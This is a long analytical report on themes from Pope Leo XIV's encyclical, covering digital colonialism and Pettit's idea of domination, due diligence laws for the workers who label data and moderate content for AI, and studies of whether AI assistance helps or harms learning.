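The Ugandan lawyer Frank Ssekamwa told Lerner and Barry-Jester that his country's choice was "the essence of digital colonialism". The idea was already familiar, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and technology, gave it its fullest form in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that technology companies, by turning human life into data, treat it as free for the taking, as colonisers once treated land, minerals and labour. They compare terms of service that nobody reads to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. They mean the word "colonialism" seriously, because they think its function is still to appropriate resources on a huge scale, even though its methods have changed.

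Couldry and Mejias accept that Instagram doesn't kill or enslave people as colonisers did, and base their comparison on colonialism's function instead. Some will still object. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that using the language of decolonisation for other causes draws attention away from Indigenous peoples' claims to land. Data also differs from land because copying it leaves the original in place. Uganda will keep its health records but may lose bargaining power, since it can't charge a drug company for access to records the company can get in Washington.

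Leo's version is narrower than Couldry and Mejias's and easier to defend. For them, a Londoner who posts holiday photographs is being colonised too. Leo applies the term to regions "marked by structural fragility and limited geopolitical relevance", where its older meaning partly applies. Even there it can mislead, because African governments also collect data on their own citizens without asking them, and a reader who looks only for foreign exploiters could miss that.

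### The slave of a kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. He calls this freedom as non-domination. His example is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. Nobody is stopping the slave from doing anything, but the master could start tomorrow for any reason or none, so the slave has to watch the master's moods and stay on his good side. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree all along. Most people would say instead that someone is unfree when others use force or threats to stop them doing something, and by that standard neither an app nor a credit score takes away much freedom.

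In Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary, roughly, when the people under it cannot effectively control how the holder uses it. A tax that citizens can challenge in court and vote down therefore interferes with them without dominating them. Besides force, Pettit counts manipulation as interference, including deceptive or non-rational ways of shaping what people believe and want.

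Pettit's account makes better sense of Leo's claims than a test of force would. If the loan applicant has no means of questioning her score, she is in the bank's power even when it approves her. Ugandan patients are exposed from the day access to their records begins, whether or not anyone misuses the records. Pettit's account also explains why promises of good behaviour don't solve the problem, since a master who acts kindly still has power over others. A check that the weaker party can use does help, and Leo asks for one in paragraph 171 when he calls for transparency and "the possibility of recourse".

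Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two philosophers who defend the older view, reply that an unused power reduces freedom only as far as its holder is likely to use it, so a slave whose master will almost certainly never interfere is almost entirely free. Pettit answers that the slave could lower the odds of interference by flattery, and that it would be odd to say grovelling had made him freer. That seems right about slaves but is less convincing about a company with millions of customers, most of whom it has no reason to single out and none of whom needs to flatter it.

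### Users who can leave

Someone who can leave whenever he likes is not a slave, and anyone can delete TikTok. Robert Taylor, in *Exit Left* (2017), argues within Pettit's own tradition that being able to leave easily and having real competition protect people from domination, often better than giving them a say does. This argument is decisive for an adult who uses an app to watch cooking videos, because she can go elsewhere if the company makes her feed worse.

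Being free to leave a platform protects people less when leaving would mean a serious loss or when they are unable to leave. A 13-year-old girl whose whole class makes its plans on one app loses her friends' company if she quits. A compulsive user is formally free to quit, but the app weakens his ability to do so. Compulsion alone isn't domination, since a man can be hooked on chess without anyone having power over him. But a platform's managers can use what they know about a user's weaknesses to change his feed whenever they choose, and he has no say in it. Some young users are therefore dominated, though only in a narrow part of their lives.

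Job applicants may find it harder to escape such systems, even if they never use social media. Derek Mobley, an American in his forties when he sued, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday and was rejected every time. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says employers make the decisions. If Mobley is right, applying to other employers didn't help him because they used the same system.

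### Whole populations

Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, whether a person or an organised body such as a company or a state, and that a system or network can't. That rules out some of Leo's more sweeping language, in which a "mentality" subjugates people, but a lender, a platform company or the US State Department could still dominate. Only individuals ultimately suffer domination, he says, but an agent can dominate them through its power over a group they belong to. Pettit has applied the same reasoning to weak states at the mercy of strong ones.

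The health agreements fit this closely. Under the texts that Human Rights Watch examined, a government that fails to provide required data could lose sums ranging from $124 million in Liberia to $1.8 billion in Nigeria. According to a leaked American memo about Zambia, where the US also wanted access to minerals, negotiators "needed to threaten or actually withdraw assistance" to make progress. Governments can refuse, as three did, but a woman in Kampala who takes HIV medicine had no part in the decision and can't do without her clinic. Uganda's agreement reduces her domination somewhat by requiring a joint review and a 180-day period to fix problems before any cut, which makes the American power over her treatment less arbitrary.

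### Leo's August address

Leo himself used the word "domination" in a speech at the Vatican to a network of Catholic legislators on 21 August 2026. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), he described "a subtle form of domination" that arises when algorithms decide who is seen, when platforms shape public debate "without accountability", and when employers put optimising systems ahead of workers' dignity. He also warned that innovation could become a vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", but he didn't mention slavery.

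*Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the political consultant Christopher Hale, who thought the pope was repeating the encyclical in smaller portions because "no one reads a 200-page encyclical". Hale is mostly right about the repetition, but what Leo meant by colonialism changed slightly. In May, he was concerned about data leaving poor regions. In August, he spoke of poorer nations relying on wealthier ones for technology, which could happen even if no health records crossed a border.

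Leo's phrase "without accountability" is close to Pettit's idea of arbitrary power, although Leo doesn't cite him. Leo says that algorithms decide who is seen, whereas on Pettit's account the dominating power is the company that sets the algorithms' goals, which at least gives legislators somebody to regulate.

### Which words are literal

Pettit treats slavery as the extreme form of being under someone's arbitrary power, a condition that comes in degrees. A person can be under such power in one matter and run the rest of her life as she likes, so even on his account nobody in these cases is a slave. "Slavery" is at most an analogy for profiling and data extraction, and only a metaphor for compulsive scrolling. Some users may literally be addicted, but researchers haven't settled that.

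The word "domination" applies literally wherever a particular body holds power over people who can't check or escape it. This includes an unexplained credit refusal, if other lenders use the same score, and the harsher health agreements, but not ordinary use of an app that people can easily leave.

"Colonialism" is an analogy in paragraph 178, since no foreign power is governing Uganda or settling its land. The analogy is distant for the Londoner's holiday photographs but close for the health agreements, in which a powerful state obtains something valuable from people who can't refuse without risking their medicines.

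## What companies and platforms are asked to do, and what law requires

Leo XIV ends his discussion of new forms of slavery by asking for supply chains transparent enough that "no competitive advantage is built upon hidden exploitation" (paragraph 179, Vatican English text). He wants companies and investors to practise due diligence by looking for abuses, preventing them and putting them right, and he wants digital platforms to cooperate with authorities and civil society against traffickers. Laws already require some of this, but legislators wrote many of them with goods in mind, so they often protect miners better than data labellers.

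| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Covers hardware and minerals? | Covers data work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | Companies must comply from July 2029 | Yes | Yes, for the largest companies |
| EU ban on forced-labour products | Applies from December 2027 | Yes | Probably not |
| UK Modern Slavery Act | In force | Yes | Yes, but requires only a yearly statement |
| UK due diligence law | Promised in November 2026 | Yes | Yes |
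| US import ban | In force | Yes | No |
| ILO convention on platform work | Adopted in June 2026, binds only states that ratify it | No | Yes, if a platform organises the work |

### Transparent supply chains

An AI developer acting on the first demand would publish the names of its data contractors, the countries they work in and what their workers earn. Hardware makers already do part of this. Apple publishes lists of its main suppliers and of the smelters and refiners in its supply chain, including those that process cobalt.

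None of the leading AI developers seems to publish a comparable list for data work. OpenAI came closest in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It reported hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and gave the nationalities of those who answered a survey, most often Filipino or Bangladeshi. It didn't report their pay. In 2023, a *Time* investigation revealed OpenAI's contract with Sama in Nairobi. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on Claude 4 that it works only with data platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe conditions, but didn't name them or give a wage. When Stanford researchers first scored ten developers on transparency in 2023, the developers met an average of only 17 per cent of the criteria on data labour.

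Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their business and supply chains, but a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. A bill would require specific disclosures and introduce fines of up to £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is greater, according to Linklaters' *UK government proposes mandatory disclosures and financial penalties*.

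EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must report on social and environmental matters, including in their supply chains. *Directive (EU) 2026/470*, which cut back several earlier laws in February 2026, lets them leave out trade secrets. It also allows a supplier with up to 1,000 employees to refuse to answer questions that go beyond a voluntary standard. A developer could try to argue that the names of its labelling firms are a trade secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary covers where the text and images came from, not who labelled them.

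### Due diligence by companies and investors

The EU's 2024 due diligence directive is the most ambitious law on Leo's second demand, but the February changes narrowed it sharply. EU companies are now covered only if they have more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Non-EU companies are covered if they have more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed that threshold, but a smaller AI developer could rely on the same labellers and have no duties under the directive.

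The directive's 2024 text covers suppliers' work on the services a company provides, as well as on its goods, so it includes labelling data for a chatbot. A company will first use information it can reasonably get, normally without questioning suppliers, to find the areas where serious harm is most likely. It will then examine those areas in depth and try to prevent or end the harm, for instance through contract terms. An AI developer would almost certainly know already that content moderation is risky. In the second step, it could ask a contractor about quotas, bonuses and access to counselling. If the contractor has fewer than 5,000 employees, the developer may ask only if it can't reasonably get the answers another way.

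Companies must check their measures at least every five years, and sooner after a significant change. Five years is a long time in this business, given that Sama's moderation work for Facebook in Nairobi lasted only about four.

Member states can't add to the core duties in general, but they can write stricter rules for specific products, services or situations. A government could therefore pass a stricter law on content moderation, but not one covering the whole technology sector.

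The February changes hurt workers most by removing the original directive's requirement that every member state let victims claim damages from a company that had failed in its duties. Giesela Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that states should provide for such claims anyway. A state that does so must guarantee full compensation, but it no longer has to make its liability rules override foreign law. If a Kenyan moderator sued in Germany, the court could therefore apply Kenyan law, as European courts usually do when the harm happened in Kenya. Supervisory authorities can still fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls the changes a massive rollback but still considers the directive a landmark for very large companies. That assessment seems fair, provided governments don't weaken the directive again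 before 2029.

They may well come under pressure to do so. In November, American trade associations told Senate leaders that the directive threatened the US economy and American sovereignty, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026). In *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (2026), Alejandro García Esteban writes that the EU has already promised Washington in a trade deal that the directive won't unduly restrict transatlantic trade. He adds that new Chinese rules restrict the supply chain information that European companies will need. This could be a serious obstacle to tracing rare earths, since most come from China.

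Investors have far fewer duties than Leo wants. The directive doesn't require banks or fund managers to examine the companies they finance, and the February changes cancelled a planned review of whether it should.

In an interview with the Catholic broadcaster EWTN on 25 September, Czerny said that companies, investors and management "owe care to the workers", according to Catholic World Report's *Church officials urge 'care for workers' amid AI race* (2026). He said workers are not "just cogs in the machine" and AI leaders shouldn't pursue profit or victory in the AI race at the expense of human dignity. The interview was mainly about AI's effect on jobs, and he wanted people to ask how AI could create more meaningful work instead of only protesting against job losses. He urged AI leaders to care for their people and employees, but many of the people in the worst conditions are not their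 employees. Due diligence is the legal tool for holding a company accountable for how those people are treated.

### Experience in France and plans in Britain

Since 2017 France has required due diligence from its largest companies, including Teleperformance, the Paris-based contractor whose moderators in Colombia and Ghana described poor conditions. In 2019 UNI Global Union and the French legal group Sherpa formally warned the company that its plan for preventing abuses was inadequate. In December 2022, after Colombia's labour ministry had opened its investigation, Teleperformance signed an agreement with UNI on union rights and safety. The law probably helped the union, but it's hard to separate its effect from that of the investigation. Neither the law nor the agreement solved the problem everywhere, since the complaints from Ghana came more than two years after the signing.

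Britain plans to follow the EU with mandatory due diligence for goods and services, which the trade minister, Lord Sarwar (2026), promised on 4 November in *Responsible Business Conduct*. It would apply to British companies with a worldwide turnover above £350 million and foreign ones with that much turnover in Britain. The threshold is much lower than the EU's, so the law could cover AI developers that the directive misses. A regulator could order companies to withdraw goods made with forced labour, but the statement includes no equivalent for services. Nobody can remove the labelling from a trained model, so a regulator would have to fine the developer or make it compensate the workers.

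Ministers will introduce the law only "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wants a clear timetable, a properly funded regulator and meaningful consequences for companies that don't comply, according to the UK Parliament's *Government will legislate on forced labour in supply chains after BIST reports* (2026). Another parliamentary committee had recommended letting victims of forced labour sue, as Linklaters' *Joint Committee on Human Rights publishes report on forced labour* explains, but Sarwar didn't mention that in the statement.

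In *One step closer to corporate responsibility*, Alena Ivanova (2026) writes for the campaign group Labour Behind the Label that the duty must also cover underpayment, forced overtime and unsafe conditions. She wants companies to work with independent unions and consider confidential testimony from workers. The broader coverage matters especially for data work, where most documented abuses fall short of forced labour. A law limited to forced labour would let a developer ignore the Ghanaian moderator's bonuses.

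### Import bans and *Doe v. Apple*

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930. Customs officers can hold a shipment on reasonable suspicion, and under a 2021 law they presume that anything from Xinjiang, China, was made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The EU adopted its own ban in 2024, which takes effect on 14 December 2027, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *UK government to review its approach to responsible business conduct*. The EU ban will apply to companies of any size.

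Both bans work by stopping physical items. Customs officers can seize a server containing tantalum mined with forced labour, but they don't see the work that a labeller in Nairobi sends over the internet. The US ban covers only goods. The EU ban covers "products", which might include packaged software but probably not a chatbot used through a website.

People harmed in a supply chain can also try to sue the buyer. In 2019 former child miners from Congo, and relatives of children who had died, sued Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla in Washington. They relied on an American trafficking law that lets victims claim damages from anyone who knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that the person knew, or should have known, used forced labour. They argued that the companies and their cobalt suppliers together formed such a venture.

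In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the miners in *Doe v. Apple*. The judges accepted that the miners had a real injury and a right to bring the case. But the court read "participation in a venture" as taking part in a shared undertaking, and held that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through a global supply chain doesn't qualify. An ordinary buyer doesn't share the supplier's business or control how it treats its workers. In 2025 the same court rejected a similar claim against chocolate companies by Malians who said they had been trafficked to cocoa farms as children.

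Despite *Doe*, a technology company can sometimes be liable. In 2023 a different appeals court let a trafficking victim sue the software company Salesforce, which had allegedly given tailored support to Backpage, a website notorious for sex trafficking advertisements. The more closely a company works with another business, the weaker its defence that it was merely a customer. Meta's software tracked the screen time of Sama's moderators, which is far more involvement than a cobalt buyer normally has. Moderators would still have to prove forced labour.

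In November 2025, the group that had represented the Congolese miners sued Apple under Washington's consumer protection law, accusing it of misleading customers about minerals from Congo and Rwanda. Apple denies the accusation. This claim doesn't require proof that Apple took part in a venture. But the group didn't ask for damages, so a victory would correct Apple's advertising without compensating the miners.

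### A convention for platform workers

The ILO adopted Convention 193, the first global treaty on platform work, on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The treaty covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. RIPESS (2026), an international network for the solidarity economy, lists data labelling and content moderation among the work covered.

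According to Valerio De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, platforms would have to pay workers in full and on time, and tell them before they start how automated systems will monitor them or affect their access to work. If software blocked a labeller's account, she could ask for a review with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano thinks this means a person must really reconsider the decision. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and platforms may well read the phrase more narrowly.

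The convention is weaker on wages. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, where there is one, but governments need only consider extending that protection to the self-employed, and many labellers are officially self-employed. The convention also gives workers the right to withdraw from "imminent and serious danger" to life or health. De Stefano applies this to online workers who see harmful content. That reading is sensible, but a moderator's trauma often builds over months, so a platform could dispute whether any one video posed an imminent danger.

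Someone who takes tasks on Remotasks easily fits the convention's definition of a platform worker. Sama's moderators in Nairobi were employees who worked office shifts. They would be covered only if Sama counted as a "digital labour platform", which uses automated decision-making systems to organise work at a client's request. The definition includes intermediaries in a subcontracting chain only if the chain includes a platform, so many moderators may have to rely on ordinary labour law.

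The convention does not yet protect anyone directly. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193 (12 June 2026)* (2026) notes that it becomes enforceable in a country only after that country ratifies it. Kenya's and Ghana's decisions on ratification will matter more to data workers than those of the countries where AI companies are headquartered, because the convention gives preference to the law of the place where people work.

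### What platforms owe the authorities

Leo's third demand is aimed at platforms that carry messages, payments and advertisements. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could spread illegal content, including traffickers' advertisements, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. A service that hosts users' content, whatever its size, doesn't have to search everything they post, but it must tell the police when it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The law's preamble gives trafficking as an example of such a crime.

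The act has two gaps that limit how much it helps people in scam compounds. Its duties on large platforms mostly don't apply to the private chats that recruiters use. It also protects users in the EU, while the gangs find most of their captives in Asia and Africa. No European law requires Facebook to remove a false job offer in Dhaka. American law requires platforms to report child sex trafficking they become aware of, but not the forced labour of adults. Banks have stricter duties in most countries, where they must report transactions they suspect involve criminal money.

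For an AI developer, cooperation would mean watching for users who produce false job offers or scam scripts, closing their accounts and passing evidence to police. OpenAI voluntarily reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write fake job offers in languages including Swahili. Legislators designed the Digital Services Act for companies that host or rank other people's content, so its rules don't fit chatbots well.

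Czerny called for stricter regulation of AI in *Welt am Sonntag* in October. He asked readers to imagine suddenly having cars but no traffic laws, when initial delight could soon give way to danger. Cars developed slowly enough for the rules to keep up, he said, but AI is moving much faster, according to PCH24.pl's *Kardynał z Watykanu ostrzega* (2026). He couldn't say whether adequate safeguards were achievable, but thought people must try. The comparison fits chatbots and deepfakes well but data workers less well, because laws on wages and safety are old and the difficulty is making them bind the client as well as the contractor.

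### Two objections

Critics of disclosure laws argue that companies simply learn to write better statements. Britain's experience supports them. Sarwar concluded that Britain's approach relied too much on voluntary action and reporting, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing laws had not kept goods linked to forced labour out of the country. Due diligence may have a similar weakness. Richard Howitt (2026) reports in *How Will Human Rights Due Diligence Laws Change Company Practice?* that speakers at a UN forum in November praised companies for becoming more aware of their effects on human rights, but questioned how far this had improved workers' lives or led to remedies.

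Some evidence suggests that disclosure laws help. techUK (2026), the British technology industry's trade association, admits that many statements were "a bit rubbish" but says the duty made firms think about their supply chains for the first time. It now wants mandatory due diligence, even though it represents the companies concerned. Guoman She's *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022) found that under a Californian law requiring large retailers and manufacturers to disclose their efforts against slavery, companies did more checking and their suppliers' human rights records improved. Disclosure seems to help when campaigners or shareholders can use it against a named company. At present they can rarely do this with data work, because they don't know who the suppliers are.

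The other common objection is that strict rules drive buyers away from the people the rules are meant to protect. The best-known evidence comes from a 2010 American law that required companies to disclose whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold financed armed groups in eastern Congo. The law didn't ban anything, but many buyers stopped buying from the region. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea, in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), estimated that the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines rose by at least 143 per cent, probably because mothers could afford less health care. Congo's government had also suspended mining for six months, so the American law may not account for the whole increase.

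Under the EU directive, a company may suspend a supplier only as a last resort. It must first consider whether suspending would do clearly more harm than the abuse, and if it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and limit the damage. It faces no penalty for staying while a plan to fix the problem has a reasonable chance of working. These safeguards cover only suspensions over abuses, so they give a developer no duty to the workers when it ends a contract to save money.

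Labelling work is much easier to move than a cobalt mine, so this objection is stronger for data workers than for miners. Meta's moderation work had already moved from Kenya to Ghana after the Nairobi lawsuits began, without any due diligence law prompting the move. The new moderators were also poor, and their work received less scrutiny. A rule that covers a company's suppliers in every country removes much of the incentive to leave that a Kenya-only rule creates, although it may also encourage the company to replace the labellers with software.

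## Intellectual humility and learning with AI

Czerny's call for intellectual humility was meant for people like the student who reads a machine-written summary and thinks she now understands the subject. He added that such summaries may contain mistakes, and that reality is full of nuances that take effort and knowledge from several fields to understand.

According to El Catolicismo, Czerny warned that people without intellectual humility get stuck in superficiality, clichés and oversimplified answers, and may also slip into ideology or mistake fake news for the truth. He wanted young people to combine humility with responsibility and patience. Responsibility here means admitting that nobody knows everything at once, and he called patience an antidote to the slogans of social media. He said learning is a long road that takes time, effort, listening and contact with other people.

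### Restraint in paragraph 140

Much of this comes from paragraph 140 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where Leo XIV calls education "a long journey requiring patience". Leo adds that people who learn about AI should also learn "to decide when and for what purpose it ought not to be used", a rule that doesn't appear in reports of Czerny's address. He supports this with Plato's remark that people learn the deepest things only after long effort and discussion, when they strike ideas together like flint until a spark appears. The remark seems to come from the Seventh Letter, which some scholars think Plato didn't write.

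Leo isn't asking anyone to give up AI. Three paragraphs earlier, he writes that people should neither demonise nor idolise their tools. But he doesn't say which uses to avoid, so a teacher who wants to apply paragraph 140 has to work that out.

Czerny fears that people will think they know what they don't, while Leo has a slightly different fear, that quick answers will extinguish "the desire to ask questions". A student could easily have one problem without the other, since she might know that she hasn't understood something and no longer care. Researchers have tested both fears, along with the simpler claim that people learn less when AI helps them.

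### Two accounts of the virtue

*Intellectual Humility: Owning Our Limitations* (2017), by Dennis Whitcomb and three other philosophers, defines intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, missing skills and bad habits of reasoning. Someone who owns a limitation admits it when it matters, cares about it and tries to do something about it. A man who admits that he never checks his facts but doesn't care has noticed his limitation without owning it.

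Robert Roberts and Jay Wood define intellectual humility differently in *Intellectual Virtues* (2007). On their account, a humble person cares unusually little about the status that comes from looking clever, typically because she cares more about knowledge. She will ask a question in a seminar even if it shows everyone that she hasn't followed the discussion. She may hardly think about her limitations.

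A vain scholar who lists his own errors so that people will admire his candour would count as humbler on Whitcomb and colleagues' 2017 account than on Roberts and Wood's. Czerny is closer to Whitcomb and colleagues, because the person he describes reading summaries misjudges what she knows, whether or not she wants to impress anyone. Roberts and Wood's account is more useful for explaining why people pass off a chatbot's answer as their own.

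Humility is different from self-doubt, since a humble surgeon can be quite certain about an operation she has done a thousand times. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that people can dwell on their limitations too much and become servile. Humility is also different from deference, which means accepting someone else's judgement. A humble patient will usually defer to a pharmacist about drug interactions, but she needn't defer to him about where it hurts. Open-mindedness is about other people's ideas, so a debater may consider every opposing view fairly and still not realize how bad he is at statistics.

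### When the AI knows more

Suppose a student gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no chemistry questions right, an AI gets 98 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree on about 212, and the AI will be right on 196 of those. If the student can't tell who is right in a given case, she should side with the AI every time, and following general advice to distrust AI would make her wrong more often. If she overrules it because she hates being corrected by a machine, she lacks humility on either account.

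Believing the right answer is different from understanding it, though. She can honestly say that the AI gives this answer and is usually right, while admitting that she couldn't explain the chemistry. It would be arrogant for her to claim that she understood it. She also can't find the 16 cases where she is right unless she learns enough chemistry to spot an error or checks another source.

This example shows a gap in Czerny's argument. A perfectly humble student could decide to ask the AI every time and never learn chemistry. Humility helps her recognize what she doesn't know, but she needs another reason to learn it, such as wanting to understand the world or having to supervise the AI one day. Whitcomb and colleagues partly fill the gap by counting the effort to overcome one's limitations as part of humility, but nobody can overcome all of them, and few people feel they ought to work out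 square roots by hand. So Leo is right to ask when and for what purpose to avoid AI, since humility alone isn't enough to decide.

### Feeling that one knows

Psychological research supports Czerny's worry about false mastery. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because the attempt showed them how much they couldn't explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts or procedures.

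The internet seems to add to the illusion. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil had some participants look up questions online, such as how a zip works, and others answer without the internet (*Searching for Explanations*, 2015). Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects. People who had searched rated themselves higher, although their searches had taught them nothing about those subjects. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people confuse what they can look up with what they know.

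Readers of AI summaries might therefore be even more overconfident than people who search the web, although the best-known comparison doesn't show this. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or a web search, and then wrote advice for a friend. The AI users reported shallower knowledge than the web searchers did. In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

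Links to sources didn't help much. Science News Explores reports in *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* that only about one in four participants clicked on any links when the AI's answers included them.

These results support Czerny's claim about superficiality but count against his claim about false mastery, because the AI users seem to have sensed that they had learned less. They could still have been overconfident, since a person who rates her knowledge at five out of seven instead of six is too confident if she deserves a three. To test his claim about false mastery properly, researchers need to compare how much people think they have learned with their test scores.

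### Trials in which learners did worse

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues made that comparison with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. One group practised maths with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, a second used a tutor version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and other traditional resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than the third group, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Pupils with the tutor did 127 per cent better in practice than the third group, but about the same in the exam.

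The pupils with the ordinary chatbot did show false mastery. They felt they had learned just as much as the others, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The chatbot got only about half the problems right, and pupils copied its mistakes, so some of the harm may have come from wrong answers rather than from copying itself.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) removed that complication by giving their assistant, GPT-5, the correct solution to every maths problem. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In each, some participants worked through a series of problems with the assistant, then lost access to it without warning for the last three. Everyone could skip a problem, and nobody lost money for a wrong answer.

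| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in than in the group without AI. When the researchers replaced this test with a pretest that everyone took without AI, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, or about one extra failure in every 17 problems.

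The skipping matters for Leo's fear about lost desire, because someone who skips a problem has chosen not to try. The evidence here is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the largest experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool, while the control groups lost nothing in the first experiment and only a panel of old solutions or general test tips in the other two. All the tests came right after a session of about 15 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years.

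Adults learning a professional skill with AI also did worse. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The paper gives a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

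The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. That fits Czerny's point about effort. But they also rated their own learning higher than the AI group did, and they were right, so AI users don't always have an illusion of mastery. Schoolchildren may be more prone to this illusion than professionals, who have learned many programming tools before and know what learning one feels like, but nobody seems to have tested this.

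Two longer studies suggest that the losses can last. In a review of the evidence, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) describes a trial by André Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. Fan also cites data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. The platform data can't prove that AI was the cause, but it seems the most natural explanation.

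### Trials in which AI helped people learn

Other trials have found that people learn more with AI, even when they are tested without it. In a trial Fan describes, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants access to an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later.

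The largest gain in Fan's review comes from an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which 968 people practised empathic communication, or responding to someone in a way that shows understanding. The participants wrote the responses, and the AI only assessed them and gave advice. On most measures they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 84th percentile. They got better at something they had to do themselves, though sceptics may doubt that anyone can measure empathy this way.

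AI can also explain school mathematics about as well as people do. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 people worked on problems in four areas of maths. Those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those given none. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference could have been due to chance. Giving no help is an easy standard to beat, and the result doesn't show that ChatGPT can replace a teacher who watches how a pupil responds.

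*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), by Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard, compared an AI tutor with well-taught physics classes in which students solved problems together. Each of the 194 students studied one topic in class and another at home with the tutor. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The instructors had carefully written the tutor's guidance so that it took students through one step at a time without giving away whole solutions. The students were also motivated and attended one of the world's most selective universities.

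A World Bank trial in Nigeria involved pupils with far fewer advantages. Martín De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025 that secondary pupils who attended a six-week after-school programme with GPT-4 and a supervising teacher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher in a final assessment than pupils who had no after-school programme. Some of the gain must therefore have come from the extra hours and the teacher, though that may not matter much to a school that couldn't otherwise offer those hours.

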